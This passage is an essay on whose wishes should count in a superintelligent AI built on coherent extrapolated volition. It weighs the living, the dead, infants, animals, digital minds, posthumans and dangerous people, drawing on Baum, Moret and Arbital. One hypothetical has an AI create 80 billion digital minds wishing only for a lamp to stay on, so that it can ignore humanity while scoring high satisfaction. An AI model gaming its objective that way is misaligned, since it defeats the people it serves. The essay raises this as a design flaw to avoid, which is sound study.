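The article concedes that the first two reasons, taken alone, would also justify counting only the people who built the AI. The builders could say that strangers' wishes might be horrible, and that their own extrapolated wishes would include everyone else if that were right. The case for "existing humans" therefore rests on fairness among people who can support the project, permit it or fight it. Giving each of them an equal share is a Schelling point, an option people settle on without negotiating because it stands out, as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station.

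The dead cannot fight the project either. Some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to it, and their wishes would probably not be alien. But the article says that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can add him later if they want to.

By that standard, designers could also ignore very young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients. Arbital includes them for other reasons. Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and the people in these groups will live in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offense, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

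The table compares these reasons with the resulting base.

| Group | Can oppose the project | Will live in the AI's future | In Arbital's base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infants and uncontacted tribes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrievable cryonics patients | No | Yes, if revived | Yes |
| Other dead people | No | No | No |
| Other mammals | No | Yes | No |
| People not yet conceived | No | Yes | No |
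| Fetuses | No | Most of them | Not stated |

An infant and a young chimpanzee have the same answers in the two middle columns, but only the infant is in the base. The reason for this difference has to be that the boundary is simple. Simplicity matters when billions of people must agree on a boundary, but other simple boundaries are available.

### Rival starting points

A commenter on Arbital's article made this objection with five invented people. Alice wants equal weight for each living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence. Dennis wants to count all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought none of these options stood out enough to end the argument.

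Alice's proposal does have a practical advantage. Governments already try to count the living, while nobody can list the members of Evelyn's group. Common estimates put the number of people ever born at more than 100 billion, so the living would have less than a tenth of the total weight under Dennis's rule. Most of the dead also left no record of what they wanted.

The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if the purpose is to stop people from fighting over the AI, designers should give each person enough influence to make fighting pointless. Equal weight gives the most powerful people a reason to fight, because it greatly reduces the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to obstruct the project, so Carol's rule might keep the peace better.

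Few people would call Carol's rule fair. But if fairness matters more than keeping the peace, an animal's inability to fight back is no reason to exclude it. Defenders of "existing humans" then need to explain why fairness extends to all humans and only to humans.

### A vote on membership needs voters

Baum calls the question of whose values count "standing". He distinguishes it from measurement, which is how the AI finds out what each member values, and aggregation, which is how it combines the results.

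His main example is a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. They may prefer to go fast, since they save time while everyone else shares the pollution. If the AI also considered people outside the car, it might drive more slowly. He cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how engineers programmed the car.

Baum argues that if designers left the AI to work out who should have standing, it would first need to know whose opinions to consult. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

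Political theorists call the question of who belongs to a people the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that a people cannot settle this question by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote. Baum cites a 2005 paper on the problem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

How much the designers' first choice of base matters depends on what its members would do. Call a base stable if its members, after reflection, would choose to keep it unchanged. Suppose humans alone would keep chimpanzees out, while humans and chimpanzees together would keep both in. Then both bases are stable, and the designers' first choice is permanent. If humans alone would instead admit chimpanzees, both starting points lead to the same base, and the first choice hardly matters.

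Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and he doesn't mind as long as each is a good place to live. That is easier to accept for someone who would in every case be counted as part of the humanity the AI serves.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes two principles that might help designers choose a starting base without a vote. Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in decisions they must obey. Under the all-affected principle, they should have a say in decisions that affect them. American pollution law affects a Canadian who fishes downstream of an American factory, but he does not have to obey it. If an AI governed the whole world, almost every living adult would be both subject to its decisions and affected by them. The principles would still give different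 results for animals if only beings who can follow rules count as subject to them.

Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected by a group's decision may depend on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He concluded that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a say, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

Posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they might no longer count as human, illustrate Goodin's difficulty. Baum thinks humanity may well prefer not to create any. If only present humans have standing, posthumans might never exist, and then the exclusion would have wronged no one. He suggests that if posthumans had standing from the start, the AI could weigh their desire to exist against people's desire to remain human. But designers can imagine posthumans with almost any desires, so they could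 get almost any result by choosing which posthumans to imagine.

The case for future generations is stronger, since some future people will almost certainly exist. Baum notes that people tend to value the future less than the present, so an AI that counted only the living might let them use up resources that later generations need. Yudkowsky also cares about the trillions who may come later, but thinks people alive now should make some of the main decisions. CEV would consider future people to the extent that the living, after reflection, cared about them.

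### Every being that can suffer

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes a base of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. This would include animals and any digital minds that turned out to be conscious. He would also include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so his cutoff is a probability, though he does not give a number for it.

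Moret's main argument is an analogy with a base that contains only men. Most people would reject such a base because men might not want to treat women fairly even after long thought, though its defenders could argue, perhaps rightly, that men would. He thinks animals face a greater risk from a human-only base, because people care less about beings unlike themselves and already inflict great suffering on farm animals for small benefits.

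He is especially worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. People might spread wild animals to other planets, or run vast numbers of digital minds without noticing that they suffer. Copying a digital mind could be much cheaper than raising a child, and a suffering program might be unable to resist or make itself understood.

Arbital replies that animals can be protected well enough without being included in the base. CEV is not a simple majority vote, so a small group with a strong wish could defeat a larger group with a weak one. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligent AI, so a committed minority might be able to prevent that harm.

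This reply is plausible for cruelty that benefits almost nobody. It is less reassuring if suffering helps produce something people want, or if most people do not believe the victims can feel anything. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people would want after long reflection. Factory farming is some evidence for Moret's pessimism, though many people buy its products without thinking much about the animals.

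Moret also denies that excluding animals is fairer. Infants are as powerless as animals, yet Arbital calls it unfair to leave infants out. If people had chosen the base in an earlier century by what seemed acceptable then, they would have excluded many powerless humans. He doesn't think simplicity makes a base morally better either, because a base of one person would be even simpler.

Including animals also has risks. Farmed chickens outnumber people, so they would outvote humanity if every being's wishes had equal weight. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be, and that predators might have violent ones. He expects the wishes of potential victims to outweigh those of predators, because avoiding intense suffering is probably the strongest desire any being has. This is a reasonable guess about extreme suffering, but we can infer little from it about how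 squirrels would want the world to be run.

Counting future beings creates another difficulty. Suppose the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted. It could create 80 billion digital minds whose only wish was for a certain lamp to stay on. It could then leave the lamp on, ignore the 8 billion humans, and still satisfy about 91 percent of all beings.

To avoid this, Moret would have the AI act at any moment only on the wishes of the beings who exist then. Those beings would foresee what the lamp minds would do and refuse to create them. But they could refuse to create posthumans for the same reason, so existing beings would still decide whether posthumans ever joined.

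Moret stops short of fully endorsing his own proposal because it carries several risks. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and misjudge their suffering. A programming error might make the AI pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted, and the more beings it had learned to consider, the worse this would be. The proposal could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

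Most countries protect beings that cannot vote by putting duties on everyone else, such as laws against cruelty to dogs. Under CEV, a being outside the base has only the protection that its members want to give it, so leaving an animal out of the base matters much more than denying it a vote. Designers could add a separate protection. Baum, for example, describes an AI that mainly tries to increase total welfare and follows society's wishes where doing so reduces welfare only slightly. But the designers would then be imposing some of their own values, which CEV was meant to avoid.

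### Leaving out dangerous people

Some people might want an AI to serve a smaller group than all living humans. Baum asks whether the group should include serial killers and others who might want terrible things. Some democracies take the vote away from convicted felons, which is a precedent for excluding such people. He warns that designers would have to define who is excluded, and that ideas about madness have changed a great deal over time.

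A 2023 note in Arbital's article describes how much damage a few such people could do under one method of combining wishes. Suppose everyone negotiates over what the AI should do, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. One percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99 percent, the average result for them if talks fail is

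0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A future worth nothing would be slightly better than this, so the one percent could demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm. The note, which credits Thomas Cederborg with the point, concludes that designers should not use a random dictator as the fallback. Choosing a different fallback would remove the threat without expelling anyone.

Arbital also suggests a check in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would first work out what everyone wants. It would then check whether the result was acceptable under the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. If not, it would recalculate without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the new result was also unacceptable, the AI would shut down safely.

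The recalculation removes parts of people's wishes rather than whole people, which seems fairer than excluding a list of villains. But concern for others comes in degrees, so it needs its own cutoff. The check also gives contributors a veto that nobody else has, so the base is less equal than it first appears.

Yudkowsky strongly dislikes giving wiser or kinder people more weight, because he thinks it is too close to taking the vote away from everyone else. He would prefer to extrapolate each person toward who they wish to be.

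### Adulthood, death and birth

Baum compares standing with the right to vote. Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital's article systematically compares the proposed base with the legal cutoffs at birth, adulthood and death. The comparison is worth making because an AI's designers would have to deal with all three.

CEV includes infants, whom every democracy excludes from voting. About a quarter of all people are under 15, according to Baum, so the difference is large. Voting ages are usually justified by children's immature judgment. That reason is much weaker under CEV, which asks what people would want if they knew far more than they do, because adults' judgment is also immature by that standard.

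Maturity still matters in measuring what an infant wants, which is why Yudkowsky worried about extrapolating a baby alone. He imagined future people making a six-year-old grow to eighteen before she could direct her own development. Her wishes would still count in the base long before she reached that age. He left it open whether an adult could choose to return to the mind of a six-year-old.

Cryonics patients are legally dead, so a base that includes them departs from the legal definition of death. Arbital limits the exception to "retrievable" patients, which makes this cutoff depend on technology, as fetal viability does. A patient no doctor can revive today might be retrievable in a century. Damage to a stored brain is also a matter of degree. If a future machine could restore half of someone's memories, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had retrieved the patient or created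 a new person.

The texts by Yudkowsky and Arbital do not mention fetuses. Whether "existing humans" includes them depends on when one thinks a human being begins to exist. Two of Arbital's reasons for including infants also apply to fetuses, since most will live in the AI's future and their relatives might take offense if it ignored them. The need for wide agreement is another reason to consider the view that life begins at conception, because people who hold it can oppose the project. However, birth is easier to check, and supporters of abortion rights might object to any earlier line.

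Designers could try to avoid the dispute by counting only those who have wishes to extrapolate. An embryo in its first week has no brain and therefore no wishes, while a fetus shortly before birth has a mind much like a newborn's. This test would put the cutoff somewhere during pregnancy, but mental life develops gradually, and nobody knows exactly when it starts. It might also be hard to explain why a newborn's very simple desires are enough to qualify.

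The proposals also don't settle how to treat people who are already enhanced. Baum treats posthumans as beings who do not exist yet. Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital sets a limit on how much of a living person's brain or body technology may replace before that person stops being an existing human. Nobody today would exclude a patient with a brain implant, but if designers build the AI much later, some living people might have had many of their neurons replaced, as in the series of replacements Chalmers imagined.

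### A list with a date

"Existing humans" works much like a tribal base roll, a list of members fixed at one date. A roll helps with the neuron series because it names individuals instead of defining a property. Someone listed as an ordinary person could stay on the roll after replacing every neuron, and nobody would have to say at which step she stopped being human. A roll does not help people who were heavily altered before the date. The list also becomes unclear if someone copies her mind, because both copies could claim her single place.

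The tribal rolls usually had a rule for descendants. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no such rule at the start, so the first members would have to decide whether to count people born later. More than 350,000 babies are born each day, so whatever date designers chose, many children would miss it by hours, much as the younger of two sisters could miss a Minnesota Chippewa deadline.

Mistakes and injustices from before the date would also affect the list. The Dawes clerks put some people in the wrong category, and their descendants still live with the results. Baum raises the graver problem that a base of living people reflects past killings. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity had they not suffered genocide. He notes that they tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, so the killings have probably changed what an AI would conclude humanity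 wants.

A rule that counts only the living could reward new killings. Baum imagines that one country builds a powerful AI and gives standing to everyone alive. A rival with a stronger army then kills that country's population, and the AI follows the wishes of the survivors. The attacker might also miscalculate and destroy itself as well, for example by causing a nuclear winter.

There are also less violent ways to change who counts. A government could encourage births in one group and discourage them in another, and a company could make millions of copies of an AI if AIs had standing. Designers themselves could choose a defensible boundary for a selfish reason. Baum compares this with American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia, which tend to match their electoral interests.

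A surprise date would make manipulation harder. Italy's government defended its sudden citizenship deadline partly by arguing that a warning would have caused a rush of applications. If designers announced that the list had closed the day before, nobody could gain by having more children or making more AI copies afterward. Nobody could gain by killing people either, provided the AI still counted the wishes of those who had died since that date. The AI would need good enough records to extrapolate those wishes. People who had reasonably expected a later date would have the same complaint as the Venezuelan family that filed one day late.

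Designers could also borrow from inheritance law, which in many countries stops a murderer from inheriting from the victim. An AI could similarly refuse to let an attack increase the attackers' influence. Baum points out that this principle has to be separate from the rule for whom to count. A rule that simply includes every living adult stops counting people when they die, so it gives no reason to object to killing them.

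### Can revision replace courts?

A legal cutoff usually comes with courts, exceptions and ways to amend it, and people who dislike it can sometimes leave the jurisdiction. CEV starts with little of this except a way to amend it. Its members could change the base, the method of counting or the entire system. Yudkowsky did not want such changes to require near-unanimous agreement, because that could preserve the programmers' mistakes.

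The same power could shrink the base. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that, if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity had one set of values and 20 percent another, the majority would vote to disenfranchise the minority.

One expulsion could also lead to others. If the remaining members divided 80 to 20 each time and expelled the smaller side, the share left after *n* rounds would be 0.8ⁿ, or about 11 percent after ten. Members who know more and think longer should foresee this. Anyone who might be in a later minority has a reason to oppose the first expulsion, unless the majority can expel one group and then forbid further expulsions. Yudkowsky thinks the members might make some rules permanent, so such a ban is possible.

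Under ordinary law, an outside court can sometimes overrule a majority, as a federal judge did after Cherokee voters excluded the Freedmen's descendants. Nobody could bring such a case under CEV. Yudkowsky suggests that a person he calls the Last Judge might inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acts and approve or reject it. The judge could stop the whole project, but could not restore one excluded group and let the rest go ahead.

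He refuses to add a bill of rights because it would impose the programmers' morality on everyone. He says that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. This is a serious reason to be cautious about a long list, but a weaker objection to a single rule that no one may expel an existing member. The terrorists and the atheist in his thought experiment could both recommend that rule, since either might end up in the minority.

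A drawback of banning expulsion is that every early inclusion would be permanent, so designers would have good reason to leave doubtful cases out at first. Arbital warns that including mammals at the start might make a mistake permanent.

CEV would also start without an exemption like the one New Jersey gives people who reject brain death. Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own wish but decided against starting that way, because people acting separately could never rewrite the rules they all shared, while people acting together could later choose to let everyone go their own way. Members who wanted an exemption would therefore have to persuade the rest.

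The ability to leave a jurisdiction may be the hardest protection to replace. Jahi McMath's family took her to a state that would treat her as alive, and the Lovings could live as a married couple in Washington, D.C. An AI's programmers can switch it off until they set it irrevocably in motion, which Yudkowsky expects them to do at some point. After that, there may be no other jurisdiction to move to.
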